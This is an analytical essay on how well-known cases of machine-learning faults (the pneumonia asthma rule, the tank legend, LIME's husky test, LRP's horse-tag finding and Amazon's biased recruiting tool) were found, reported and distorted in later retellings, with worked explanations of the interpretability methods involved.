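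In the 2017 abstract, Caruana traces the idea to a meeting where he and his colleagues asked the project's doctors about the rule. The doctors said it was probably a true pattern, since patients with asthma probably noticed breathing trouble sooner, sought help earlier, and went straight into hospital, or possibly even into intensive care. These were informed guesses, but the 2015 paper had presented the part about intensive care as fact.

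Caruana has also become less sure that the neural network had learned the pattern. The 2015 paper states that if the rule learner had learned it, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". He softened this in the abstract and again six months later, in slides for a talk (Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*). The writer Brian Christian interviewed him for *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a book about machine learning and human values, and gives the story at greater length. The four accounts compare as follows:

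| Account | Where patients with asthma went | Whether the network had learned the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, 2015 | usually straight to intensive care | "certainly" |
| Abstract, February 2017 | probably hospital, possibly intensive care | "pretty sure" |
| Slides, August 2017 | often intensive care | "probably" |
| Christian's book, 2020 | "probably" intensive care, as Caruana recalls the doctors' words | "must have", in Christian's words |

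It is reasonable to infer that the network learned the asthma pattern, because the network in the 1997 comparison had the asthma variable and the GA2M later found the pattern in the same patients. But the team could have checked this without reading the network. For each test patient without asthma, they could have changed the asthma answer to "yes", raised the disease count by one, and seen whether the predicted risk fell. Neither the 2015 paper nor the two 2017 accounts mention such a test.

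The same test on each of the other inputs would probably have shown that chronic lung disease and chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which would have partly answered the worry about unknown faults. It would have missed faults that appear only when several inputs combine. Somebody would also have had to think of testing inputs that seemed harmless, whereas people reading the learned rules saw a suspicious pattern without looking for one.

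Whether the doctors guessed right about intensive care matters because other explanations lead to different decisions. Doctors may have admitted patients with asthma whose pneumonia was mild and sent similar patients without asthma home. The data covered only hospital patients, so those with asthma would then have died less often simply because they were less ill. Missing answers could also have contributed, as with chest pain, if staff recorded asthma less often in patients who arrived too ill to talk.

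In the made-up hospital, 20% of patients with asthma would die if sent home, without the intensive care that was saving so many of them. If most of them had mild cases, the figure might be closer to 6%, and sending them home would cause about 10 extra deaths per 1,000 instead of 150. The data would show the same pattern in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart by reading the model.

Caruana and colleagues write that patients with asthma have a much higher risk if they are not hospitalized, but they cite no clinical study of this. Their seven references are all to the project's own papers or to work on statistical methods. A useful study would compare patients with and without asthma who were equally ill on arrival, and record where each was treated. The project's second set of records covered some patients treated at home and noted some admissions to intensive care, so it could have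 been used for a small comparison of this kind.

### Who found the rule

The 2015 paper does not name the person who discovered the rule. In the 2017 abstract, the rule learner learned the rule "one night" and the researchers took it to the next project meeting. In Christian's more detailed version, Richard Ambrosino noticed the rule one night while training the rule-based model he was building. He showed it to Caruana, who remembers him saying that it didn't make any sense. The two then took it to the doctors.

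This is plausible, since Ambrosino was the lead author of the 1995 paper on the rule learner. But the details come from Caruana, more than twenty years later. The conversation in the book is no stronger evidence than the short account in the 2015 paper, because both rely on his memory. None of these accounts quotes Ambrosino or the doctors Gregory Cooper and Michael Fine. Caruana and colleagues thank Cooper and Fine for help with the pneumonia data and model, so the two men may well have seen the story before publication, which would be weak support for it.

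The wording of the rule has changed too. In Christian's book, it ends with advice to treat the patient at home. The project's papers describe rules that predicted only whether a patient would live or die. A rule in that format would have read "if the patient has asthma, predict survival", perhaps with further conditions. The project aimed to use such predictions to decide whom to admit, and the advice to treat the patient at home would have come from that step rather than from the rule.

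Writers who weren't there have changed the story further, often by replacing the rule learner:

- Ahmad, Eckert and colleagues, in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2018), write that regression models revealed the pattern, and that asthma was one of the top predictors. The 2015 paper makes neither claim.
- A summary of Christian's book on the forum LessWrong lists the case as a neural network that thought asthma reduced the risk of pneumonia. The same page quotes the passage in which Ambrosino finds the rule in a different model, and the risk in question was that of dying from pneumonia, not of catching it.
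- Alexander Chestnut, who reviewed the book in 2024 for a Hofstra University journal, writes that Caruana's own neural network showed the asthma link, and that his protests were part of the reason why nobody used it.
- VentureBeat's *When AI flags the ruler, not the tumor* credits the rule-based model correctly but has Caruana going back twenty years later to examine the old neural network. In fact he and his colleagues trained a new GA2M on the old data.

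These mistakes all affect the lesson of the story. If the neural network itself had shown the asthma link, that would show people can find faults in a black box, and the case for readable models would be weaker. If Caruana had examined the old network years later, there would be direct evidence of what it had learned, rather than only an inference from other models.

Caruana's own examples have also changed. The 2015 paper names two other patterns that might be faults like the asthma one, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The 2017 abstract gives chest pain and heart disease, and in 2022 he adds an obstructed airway. None of the 46 inputs has that name, but it may refer to chronic lung disease or to stridor, a noise made by narrowed airways.

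Age is a clearer example of how the story has grown. In 2015 Caruana and his coauthors attributed the drop in risk above age 100 to small numbers of patients. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said a model would rate a 105-year-old with asthma, heart disease and a blocked airway as low-risk because such patients usually get very good treatment. The journal's introduction attributes the asthma pattern to "other similar models" and the explanation to earlier research, as if Caruana had only read about them.

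Caruana said in the same interview that every model ever trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are wrong for its purpose, but he gave no count to support this. If he is right, the team had good reason to worry about faults it hadn't seen. But the pneumonia data provide less support than his lists suggest, because the chest-pain example rests on a wrong name and the age example rests on a handful of patients.

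He also told a Microsoft Research podcast that his network was the most accurate model anyone could train on the data, but the 1997 comparison had no clear winner. His claim makes the story more striking, because it implies that the team gave up a clearly better model for safety.

### The pneumonia case and the four questions

The neural network, which the team set aside, was not transparent, but the rule learner's output was. Even so, its rule sets were so long that a reader could have missed the asthma rule. Caruana says the rule learner didn't learn rules about chest pain or heart disease, but it may have learned them without anyone noticing.

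Inspection probably found the fault in the rules. Caruana's is the only first-hand account, but the 2015 model supports it by showing the same pattern in the same patients. The fault in the neural network was inferred, and the explanation for the pattern was a guess that nobody is known to have checked.

The claim that the asthma finding caused the neural network's rejection is the weakest part of the story. Caruana first published this reason about twenty years later, to introduce a readable model he was proposing, which gave him a motive to emphasise readability. Logistic regression also had practical advantages, such as needing fewer inputs. The network was only a candidate for a trial, so rejecting it meant not taking it further. The rejection wasn't permanent, since Caruana helped publish another neural network for pneumonia in 2005. The account is believable, but a memo or minutes from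 the 1990s would be much better evidence.

**Would outcome testing or ordinary review have led to the same decision?** Testing accuracy on more hospital patients would not have led to the same decision, but other measures might have. VentureBeat quotes a speaker who says that the cost of care or the number of days in hospital would have shown that patients with asthma were "high-risk survivors". A doctor who looked through the network's predictions for a few patients with asthma might also have objected. The trial that the project proposed in 1997 could have exposed the problem, but by then doctors might already have sent some patients with asthma home.

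## Tanks, huskies and horse photographs: famous examples with no deployment behind them

Three other stories about classifiers, which are models that sort things into categories, often appear alongside the asthma rule. In the first, a neural network meant to find tanks for an army learned to recognise the weather instead. In the second, a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. In the third, a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture.

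None of these stories describes an organisation that stopped using a model because someone had examined how it worked. Researchers need only a faulty model and someone who spots the fault to show that a method can reveal it. Showing that the finding changed a decision also requires an organisation that was using the model or planned to, and some record of why it abandoned the model.

### Where the tank story came from

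*Picasso* (2017), a paper about a tool for visualising what image classifiers respond to, opens with a popular version of the tank story. The US Army wanted a network that could spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained one on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then classified another 100 photographs without a mistake. But in the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The researchers' tank photographs came from cloudy days and their empty forests from sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

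In this story, the failure shows up in the Pentagon's tests, and someone then works out the cause from the old photographs; nobody examines the network. If the story were true, it would support testing a model on data from a new source.

The tank story probably isn't true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, collects about twenty versions and finds no original source for any of them. The earliest printed version is in a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who call it a "legend". A similar story had appeared in a BBC documentary in November 1991. *Detecting Tanks* (2015), a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, points out that Hubert Dreyfus printed almost the same passage in a 1992 book but left out the word "legend". Neither the article nor the book cites a source.

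The details change from one telling to the next. These versions all come from the essay's collection:

| Version | What the network had to tell apart | What it learned instead | How the failure came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article, 1992 | Woods with and without tanks | Sunny and cloudy days | New photographs of the same woods |
| University lecture, 2002 | Friendly and enemy tanks | Glamorous and fuzzy photographs | Robot tanks fired at everything or nothing |
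| Statistics textbook, 2007 | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Arizona sun and grey steppes | A demonstration for the military |
| Video, 2011 | Forest with and without tanks | Two rolls of film, developed differently | The researchers noticed within hours |
| Beginner's guide to AI, 2012 | Scenes with and without tanks | Morning and afternoon shadows | It reported a tank that was completely hidden |

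Even the weather has switched sides. In 1992 the tanks were in sunshine, and in the version that *Picasso* quotes they were under cloud.

A real project resembles the story. Laveen Kanal, an engineer, wrote in 1991 that his team at Philco-Ford had worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s. The method worked well enough that the Army agency paying for it classified the final reports. Kanal mentions no failure. A 1962 report connected with the work describes a processing step that removes a picture's overall brightness, which would have made it hard for the system to rely on the weather.

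The computer scientist Edward Fredkin claimed in a 2013 email that the tank story came from him. He remembered a talk in Los Angeles, about fifty years earlier, on a network that could detect tanks. He remembered saying from the audience that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, and suggesting that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* proposes that the talk was about Kanal's project, and that people who repeated Fredkin's suggestion gradually came to state it as fact.

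This explanation is plausible but unproven. Fredkin was recalling something from half a century earlier, and his email doesn't name the speaker. He also remembered a "random net" that learned by training, whereas Kanal says his team set the weights statistically rather than by iterative training. Because the Army classified the reports, nobody can completely rule out a failure. Still, as *Detecting Tanks* argues, many people would have worked on such a project, and none has come forward to confirm the story.

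Mistakes of this kind do happen. The essay quotes Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whose team photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol. His students photographed one class at a time, and different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days. The classifier seemed surprisingly good until a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influence a model's output, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich's account is first-hand, and the post-hoc explanation revealed a real fault, but the model was part of a research project and he doesn't describe anyone using it.

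### The classifier that told huskies by the snow

The husky story comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), the paper that introduced a post-hoc method called LIME. LIME explains one prediction at a time, using only the classifier's inputs and outputs. For a photograph, it works like this:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and record the classifier's output for each copy.
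3. Fit a simple linear model that predicts these outputs from which patches are visible. Copies close to the original photograph count for more.
4. Limit the linear model to a small number of patches, and show the user the ones that raised the score.

The linear model is the one that makes this total as small as possible:

error = Σ e^(−D² / σ²) × (f − g)²

For each copy, *f* is the classifier's output, *g* is the linear model's estimate and *D* is the distance from the original. σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls as *D* grows.

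Suppose a photograph has three patches, showing snow, the animal's face and a tree, and the classifier gives the whole picture a 90% chance of showing a wolf. Greying out the snow lowers that to 20%, greying out the face lowers it to 85%, and greying out the tree leaves it at 90%. The linear model that fits these results starts at 0.15, adds 0.70 if the snow is visible and 0.05 if the face is, and adds nothing for the tree, so LIME would highlight the snow.

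Ribeiro and colleagues point out that greying out patches can't explain some predictions, such as when a model calls a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone, which isn't confined to any one patch. The tank network, had it existed, might have been a similar case if it measured the brightness of the whole picture. The linear model may also fit badly if the classifier behaves erratically even close to the original photograph, but a user can measure the fit.

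The researchers deliberately built a faulty classifier to test whether explanations help people notice a fault. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The classifier was a logistic regression, which is normally transparent. But its inputs were numbers from inside Inception, Google's image-recognition network, so a reader could not have learned anything about snow from its coefficients.

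The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The researchers asked the students whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then the students saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again.

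| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped students identify the cue. Their effect on trust is less certain, because there was no control group and some students may have thought harder the second time. Students also saw only a bad classifier, so the study can't show whether explanations would have lowered trust in a good one. After seeing ten predictions, two of them wrong, 17 of the 27 students already didn't trust the classifier. A larger test with huskies on snow would have shown the fault to everyone.

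Retellings of the husky experiment often present the model's reliance on snow as an accident. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), for example, describes a trained network that relied on snow, without mentioning that the researchers had chosen the photographs to produce this result.

The LIME paper also reports a fault that nobody had introduced on purpose. The researchers trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, using a well-known collection of posts from online discussion groups. The classifier scored 94.0% on the collection's test messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

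The researchers then collected 819 web pages on each subject, and the classifier scored only 57.3% on them. A second version, trained after they removed many of the misleading words by hand, scored 69.0% on the web pages but 88.6% on the original test. Someone who relied on the original test would have chosen the worse classifier. Most of the online workers who compared LIME's explanations for the two versions chose the better one.

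This is closer to the asthma case than the husky experiment is, because the fault raised the score on the standard test. But the web pages were enough to reveal the fault, without any explanations, and the workers were only answering a question in a study.

### The tag on the horse photographs

The horse photographs belong to PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 images in 20 categories that researchers used to compare classifiers. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small areas of texture across the whole picture and gives the summary to a linear model. The two scored almost the same on horses, 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the neural network, on a measure that reaches 100% when a model ranks every horse picture above all the others.

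The researchers looked for differences with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP. This method starts with the model's final score for "horse" and divides it among the units in the layer before, then among the units in the layer before that, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit passes its share back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the share, or relevance, of unit *j*, and zᵢⱼ is what input *i* contributed to it. If a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and received 3 from one input and 1 from another, it passes 0.6 back to the first and 0.2 to the second. In principle each step preserves the total, so the pixels' scores add up to the final score, and a heatmap can display them. For the Fisher vector classifier, the researchers had to add a stabilising number to avoid dividing by values near zero, so the scores no longer add up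 exactly.

Unlike LIME, LRP uses the model's internal weights, but it is still a post-hoc explanation because people look at the heatmap and not at the weights.

The neural network's heatmaps were brightest on the horse, but the Fisher vector classifier's were brightest in the bottom left corner. A closer look at that corner revealed a copyright tag, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), where they edited pictures to test it. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled it a horse.

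The 2019 paper's title refers to a horse that seemed to understand questions but was watching the questioner's face. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the horse couldn't answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face, so changing the test revealed what he was doing.

Lapuschkin and colleagues say that the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade and would probably still be unnoticed without methods like LRP. They call this clear evidence that observing a model's behaviour doesn't work, but that goes too far, because they don't report that anyone had looked for such a problem and missed it. Other tests had already shown that classifiers depended too much on the image collections they were trained on. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros in which a car classifier's accuracy fell from 57% to 36% when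 they applied it to PASCAL's photographs. A test like that doesn't show the cause, whereas the heatmap showed that the classifier was relying on the tags.

Bach and colleagues recommended using heatmaps to choose between models and to improve image datasets. Neither paper reports that anyone withdrew a classifier or changed the benchmark as a result. The neural network would have been the better choice on overall accuracy alone, averaging 72.12% across the 20 categories against 59.99% for the Fisher vector classifier.

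By 2019 the researchers had found that the neural network also had a fault, which was that it recognised aeroplanes partly by the borders of the picture. The software had padded each photograph into a square by repeating its edge pixels, which for aeroplanes usually produced plain blue strips. In 2015 the researchers had concluded that such networks rely on the object and ignore its surroundings, and had listed aeroplanes among the clearest examples. The scores in the two papers are identical in every category, so they almost certainly come from the same network.

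The researchers had looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories without noticing this. They found it with a program that groups heatmaps with similar patterns, so that a person can examine a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. People looking for a fault can miss it in a large set of explanations, just as they can in a long list of rules.

These studies date from 2015 to 2019 and concern models that are small by today's standards. Later researchers have put explanation methods through harder tests, with mixed results, and the 2019 paper itself shows that the choice of method matters. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP and an older method, sensitivity analysis, to networks that had learned to play the video game Breakout by digging a tunnel through a wall of bricks. LRP marked the tunnel as important, but sensitivity analysis gave it no weight, so someone using only sensitivity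 analysis would have missed the networks' main strategy.

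## Amazon's recruiting tool, 2014 to 2018 and after

Unlike the makers of the husky and horse classifiers, Amazon was building a tool it hoped to use, and it gave the project up. The story came out on 10 October 2018 in Dastin's Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), which relied on five anonymous sources who knew the project. Almost everything known about the tool still comes from that report.

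### What five people told Reuters

Amazon began work on the tool in 2014, setting up a team in its Edinburgh engineering office that grew to about a dozen people. The team wanted software that could search the web for people worth recruiting and review applicants' CVs. One source described the "holy grail" as an engine that would pick the best five candidates from 100 CVs, whom Amazon would then hire. The tool gave candidates one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products on Amazon.

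The team built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and taught each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The models learned to give little weight to skills that most IT applicants had, such as programming. They favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, including "executed" and "captured".

By 2015 the company had realised that the tool's ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not neutral between men and women. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name.

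Dastin shows how many of his sources stood behind most of these claims:

| Claim | Who told him |
|---|---|
| The tool gave one to five stars | Some of the five |
| It marked down graduates of two women's colleges | "People familiar with the matter" |
| It favoured "executed" and "captured" | One person |
| Executives lost hope for the project | "The people" |
| The results were almost random | "The people" |
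| Amazon kept a much weaker version for simple chores | One person |
| A new Edinburgh team was trying again | Another person |

The sentence about the word "women's", the most famous detail, has no attribution, although the next sentence is attributed to people familiar with the matter.

He doesn't say what jobs the sources held, or whether any of them heard the executives discuss the project.

### How a model comes to mark down a word

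According to Dastin, the models learned from patterns in CVs that people, mostly men, had sent to Amazon over ten years. This explains only part of the problem, because whether a mostly male collection of CVs leads to a penalty for "women's" depends on what the model compares the CVs with.

A small made-up example shows why. Suppose 8,000 men and 2,000 women applied to a company over ten years, and it hired 1,000 of them. One in five of the women's CVs contains "women's", and none of the men's do. The word "executed" appears on 30% of the men's CVs and 15% of the women's. The model uses simple Bayes, one of the methods in the 1997 pneumonia comparison, which works out the weight of each word separately:

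weight = ln(share of good examples with the word / share of comparison examples with the word)

It adds up the weights of the words on a CV and, as in logistic regression, turns the total into a probability. The good examples are the CVs of the people the company hired. Here are the weights for three versions of the example:

| Comparison examples | Whom the company hired | Weight of "women's" | Weight of "executed" |
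|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicants | 800 men, 200 women | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected applicants | 900 men, 100 women | −0.75 | +0.06 |
| Profiles from the web, half of them women's | 800 men, 200 women | −0.92 | +0.18 |

When the company hires men and women at the same rate and the model compares hired with rejected applicants, "women's" appears on 4% of the CVs in both groups, so the word gets a weight of zero even though men sent in four fifths of the CVs.

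If the company hired only 100 of the 2,000 women, the word "women's" appears on 2% of the hired CVs and 4.2% of the rejected ones. The model then copies the recruiters' preference. A CV that would otherwise have a 50% chance of being hired falls to 32% if it mentions a women's chess club.

Comparing hired CVs with web profiles produces a penalty for the word even though the recruiters treated everyone alike. The word appears on 4% of the hired CVs and 10% of the web profiles, so the model associates it with people unlike those the company usually hires.

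Amazon's team wanted to find candidates on the web, so it may have used a comparison like this, but Dastin doesn't say. Later writers made different assumptions. Rachel Goodman, then a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, assumed in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* (2018) that the software looked for CVs similar to those of Amazon's current engineers, a method she writes is almost certain to reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce. The campaign group Privacy International, in *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, assumed instead that the tool learned from Amazon's past hiring decisions. The tool Goodman describes could have penalised women even if Amazon's recruiters had always been fair, whereas if Privacy International is right, the penalty is also evidence about the recruiters.

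### Why editing the words was not enough

Amazon changed the programs to treat "women's" and the other known terms as neutral. The sources told Dastin that this did not guarantee the models would not sort candidates in other ways that could be discriminatory.

The made-up company that hired 900 men and 100 women shows how this could happen. Suppose someone sets the weight of "women's" to zero, but the model also gives a weight of +0.06 to each of 200 words like "executed", all twice as common on men's CVs. On average, these words add 3.6 to a man's total and 1.8 to a woman's. The difference of 1.8 is more than twice the penalty that the edit removed.

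Someone reading this model would probably notice the −0.75 next to "women's" but would have no reason to worry about the +0.06 next to "executed". If each of Amazon's 500 models had one weight for each of its 50,000 terms, there were also 25 million weights to read, which would take about 289 days at one per second without a break.

Retraining the model without the word "women's" might make the problem harder to see. Simple Bayes would keep the other weights the same, but a logistic regression fits all its weights together, so it could move some of the penalty to words that often appear near "women's", such as "netball" or "sorority". Similarly, a pneumonia model without the asthma variable could start to treat wheezing as protective.

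Other terms act as proxies but may also be relevant to the job. Goodman lists some that could stand in for race, including postcodes, membership of a Black student union and the languages a person speaks. An employer could delete postcodes without losing much useful information, but it might need someone who speaks Spanish. The name of a women's college gives a model information about the applicant's education as well as her sex.

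Comparing the average scores of men and women who applied for the same job would have shown whether editing the terms had made much difference. The team would have needed to know each applicant's sex and to decide how much of any gap came from real differences in experience.

### Editing the terms and ending the project

There is much better evidence for why Amazon edited the terms than for why it disbanded the team. It edited the terms because the models were treating them unfairly. Dastin doesn't date the edit, but it came after someone noticed the bias, which had happened by 2015. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, so the project continued after people at the company knew about the bias, possibly for more than a year.

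The sources said Amazon disbanded the team because executives had lost hope for the project. Much later in the article, they add that the data behind the models were poor and that the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. It was returning results "almost at random", and Amazon shut the project down.

A hiring tool that picks people almost at random has an AUC close to 0.5 and would be useless even if it treated men and women alike. This problem alone could explain why executives gave up on Amazon's tool. Bias alone is a weaker explanation, because Amazon had already tried to fix it and could have tried again.

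The tool could have been both biased and almost random if its models gave a lot of weight to words that reflect an applicant's sex but are poor predictors of how well that person would do the job. The two problems may also have affected different models, since the sources described the bias in technical jobs and the poor recommendations in all kinds of jobs.

The bias could still have influenced the executives. Goodman points out that a hiring method that screens out far more women than men can be illegal under American employment law, even if the employer didn't intend that result. A company that couldn't promise to remove the bias might reasonably have worried about being sued. But Goodman also says that such lawsuits are very rare, because people who never get an interview can seldom find out why they were rejected. Dastin reports no discussion of legal risk inside Amazon.

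Readers could easily miss the second problem, the random results. Dastin says that executives lost hope for the project just after the paragraphs on bias, but doesn't mention the random results until many paragraphs later. The headline mentions only the bias.

The report also leaves out how anyone found the bias. It doesn't give the type of model, so readers can't tell whether the models were transparent. In the caption to a graphic, Dastin writes only that the tool marked down the word "women's" until "the company discovered the problem".

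Some details suggest that the specialists read the models. They knew that particular words raised or lowered a score, and Amazon edited the programs to change how they treated those words. A model that recognises 50,000 terms could well have been a simple one with a weight for each term.

But the specialists could have learned all of this without reading the model's weights. They could have compared the scores of the same CV with and without "women's chess club captain". They could have made any model neutral to "women's" by deleting the word from every CV before the model processed it. Or they may have noticed that few women were getting five stars, and only then looked for the words responsible. Dastin writes that the company realised the tool wasn't rating candidates in a gender-neutral way. That sounds more like they compared scores than read weights, though he may have been simplifying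 for a general audience.

### Whether recruiters used it

Amazon told Dastin that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". His sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new staff, but never relied only on its rankings. He adds that Amazon did not dispute that recruiters looked at the recommendations.

Both accounts may be true. Recruiters might have used the tool to find people to approach, and Amazon might not count that as evaluating candidates because those people had not applied. Alternatively, Amazon may have meant that nobody made a decision based on the scores. The company gave no further explanation.

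Amazon's denial doesn't appear in every version of the Reuters story. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a copy of the story from the same day, reports that Amazon declined to comment on the tool and said it was committed to diversity and equality. Amazon probably sent its denial after Reuters first published the story.

If recruiters only glanced at the recommendations, the tool probably harmed few people, though a woman it ranked too low for a recruiter to notice would never have known. Amazon's account is that it ended an experiment, while the sources' account is that it withdrew a tool that had already played a small part in hiring.

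### How the reason changed in the retelling

Reuters' customers and competitors retold the story within hours. Fortune (2018) stayed close to the original, including the verbs the tool favoured and the two colleges. Other writers changed the story by presenting the bias as the reason the project ended. The first sentence of Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) says that Amazon abandoned the project because of bias against women.

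Goodman, whom Dastin had quoted as an expert in the Reuters report, wrote two days later that Amazon "canned" the project "just a year later", when the discrimination became clear. According to the Reuters report, Amazon noticed the bias by 2015 and disbanded the team by early 2017. By placing the cancellation in 2015, Goodman leaves out the period in which Amazon edited the terms and kept going, which makes the discovery seem to have ended the project at once. Later in the same article, she writes that Amazon stopped after its programmers had failed to fix the problem. This is closer to the Reuters account but still omits the random results.

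Privacy International gives the dates correctly, but it says Amazon abandoned the tool because the company could not ensure that it wouldn't learn other ways of discriminating. The sources had warned that editing the tool might not prevent this, but they never gave that as the executives' reason for giving up. Privacy International also says Amazon used the tool to select candidates from 2014 to early 2017, without mentioning that Amazon denied this.

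It calls the case an example of the transparency problems that AI poses. Someone who believes the specialists read the weights could instead cite it to show the benefits of transparency. The report doesn't describe the models well enough to support either conclusion.

The headline of the journalist Rene Millman's article, *AI recruitment tool pulled by Amazon for sex bias*, gives bias as the reason Amazon dropped the tool, but the text says that the tool recommended unqualified people and that executives lost hope. People who read only the headline would have learned the wrong reason.

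An apparently machine-written summary on the Longterm Wiki, a reference site, changes the reason further. It says executives lost confidence that the tool could be made "reliably fair or interpretable". In the Reuters report, the word "interpretable" comes from Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who was talking about hiring algorithms in general and had no stated connection with Amazon's project. The summary seems to have attributed his concern to Amazon's executives. Someone who read only this summary would think Amazon dropped the tool partly because people couldn't interpret it.

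All these writers depended on the Reuters report. No member of the Edinburgh team seems to have published an account under their own name.

### Amazon's later hiring software

In 2018 one source told Dastin that Amazon was still using a "much-watered down version" of the old engine for simple jobs, such as removing duplicate candidate profiles from databases. Another said that a new team in Edinburgh was trying automated hiring again, this time with a focus on diversity.

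Amazon's job advertisements fit this account. *Machine Learning Scientist*, an undated advertisement for Edinburgh, seeks someone to build "fair systems which automate recruitment processes" and help the company recruit diverse teams. It mentions SageMaker, which Amazon launched in late 2017, so the company must have written the advertisement after the old team had gone.

Four years after the Reuters report, a leaked memo showed that Amazon had a system called Automated Applicant Evaluation for assessing applicants. ERE (2022), a trade publication for recruiters, reported that work on the system had begun years earlier. Amazon had also offered hundreds of its recruiters money to leave, but ERE warned against assuming that the software was replacing them.

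In an undated article about its hiring methods, Amazon says that for some types of job it uses machine learning to pick out candidates who can move forward without waiting for a recruiter to read their CV, and that it sends all other CVs to recruiters. If the system works as Amazon describes, it can advance candidates without human review but can't reject them. Bias could still matter, because candidates the software passes over would have to wait longer and compete for a recruiter's attention.

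Amazon describes outcome testing in which it studies each tool before launch to check that it benefits different groups similarly, then monitors the results by sex and race. Amazon also says that successful candidates tend to be more diverse when it uses the tool, but it gives no figures and does not describe its tests in enough detail for outsiders to check them.

Edinburgh is one of four main sites of the organisation that Amazon's *Recruiting Engine* describes. Amazon's *Machine Learning Engineer II, Intelligent Talent Acquisition* (2025), an advertisement for a job in Edinburgh, lists "automated applicant evaluation" and duplicate profile detection among the team's systems. The first has the same name as the system in the 2022 memo, and the second is a chore that the old engine had taken on, according to Dastin's source. The advertisement also mentions deep learning and large language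 models, which nobody can read the way they could read a list of word weights.

Amazon now asks applicants for some of these jobs to care about explanations as well as fairness. *Applied Scientist, Intelligent Talent Acquisition*, an Edinburgh advertisement from May 2026, repeats a sentence from the undated advertisement almost word for word but changes "fair systems" to "fair and explainable systems". The job involves methods such as representation learning, in which a model creates its own numerical descriptions of people and jobs. Explanations of such a model would usually have to be post-hoc.

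Amazon has also published one measure of how well its screening works. In an article on its hiring methods that looks ahead to 2026, the company says it uses technology at the first screening to rate how well candidates fit a role. It says that among candidates who reach an interview, those rated this way are 24% more likely to get a positive result from the first round. If half of the other candidates succeeded, for example, 62% of the rated candidates would have.

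This suggests that the new tools do better than the old one, whose results were nearly random, although Amazon doesn't say whether the two groups were applying for similar jobs. The comparison also doesn't cover the people who were screened out. If the software wrongly gave many good female engineers low ratings, they would not reach an interview, and the 24% would not change.

In April 2026 Amazon began to offer hiring software to other employers. *Amazon Connect Talent for AI-powered hiring (now available in Preview)* (2026), from the company's cloud-computing arm, AWS, announces AI agents that interview candidates by voice, test them and score them. The product is for large-scale hiring, such as shops hiring holiday staff. The Indian Express' *Amazon unveils AI tools to automate hiring and supply chain decisions* reports that candidates will know that an AI is screening them. AWS's *Amazon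 Connect Talent FAQs* describes the product as "informed by technology Amazon uses" to hire hundreds of thousands of its own workers each year.

According to Quartz (2026), recruiters see scores and transcripts without candidates' names or CVs, which would prevent them from reacting to a phrase like "women's chess club captain" on a CV. But the scoring software still has to process what candidates say, and perhaps how they say it. Goodman warned in 2018 that systems that analyse interviews could disadvantage some ethnic groups because of their speech patterns.

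AWS promises that recruiters will find "nothing hidden, everything explainable", with a record of every interview and job-related reasons for each score. A recruiter could compare the reasons with the transcript and spot a score that made no sense, but might still read every explanation without noticing that the software scores one group lower than another.

### The four questions about Amazon's tool

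It is not publicly known whether the old models were transparent. They would have been readable in principle if they assigned a weight to each of 50,000 terms, but it's not known whether they did.

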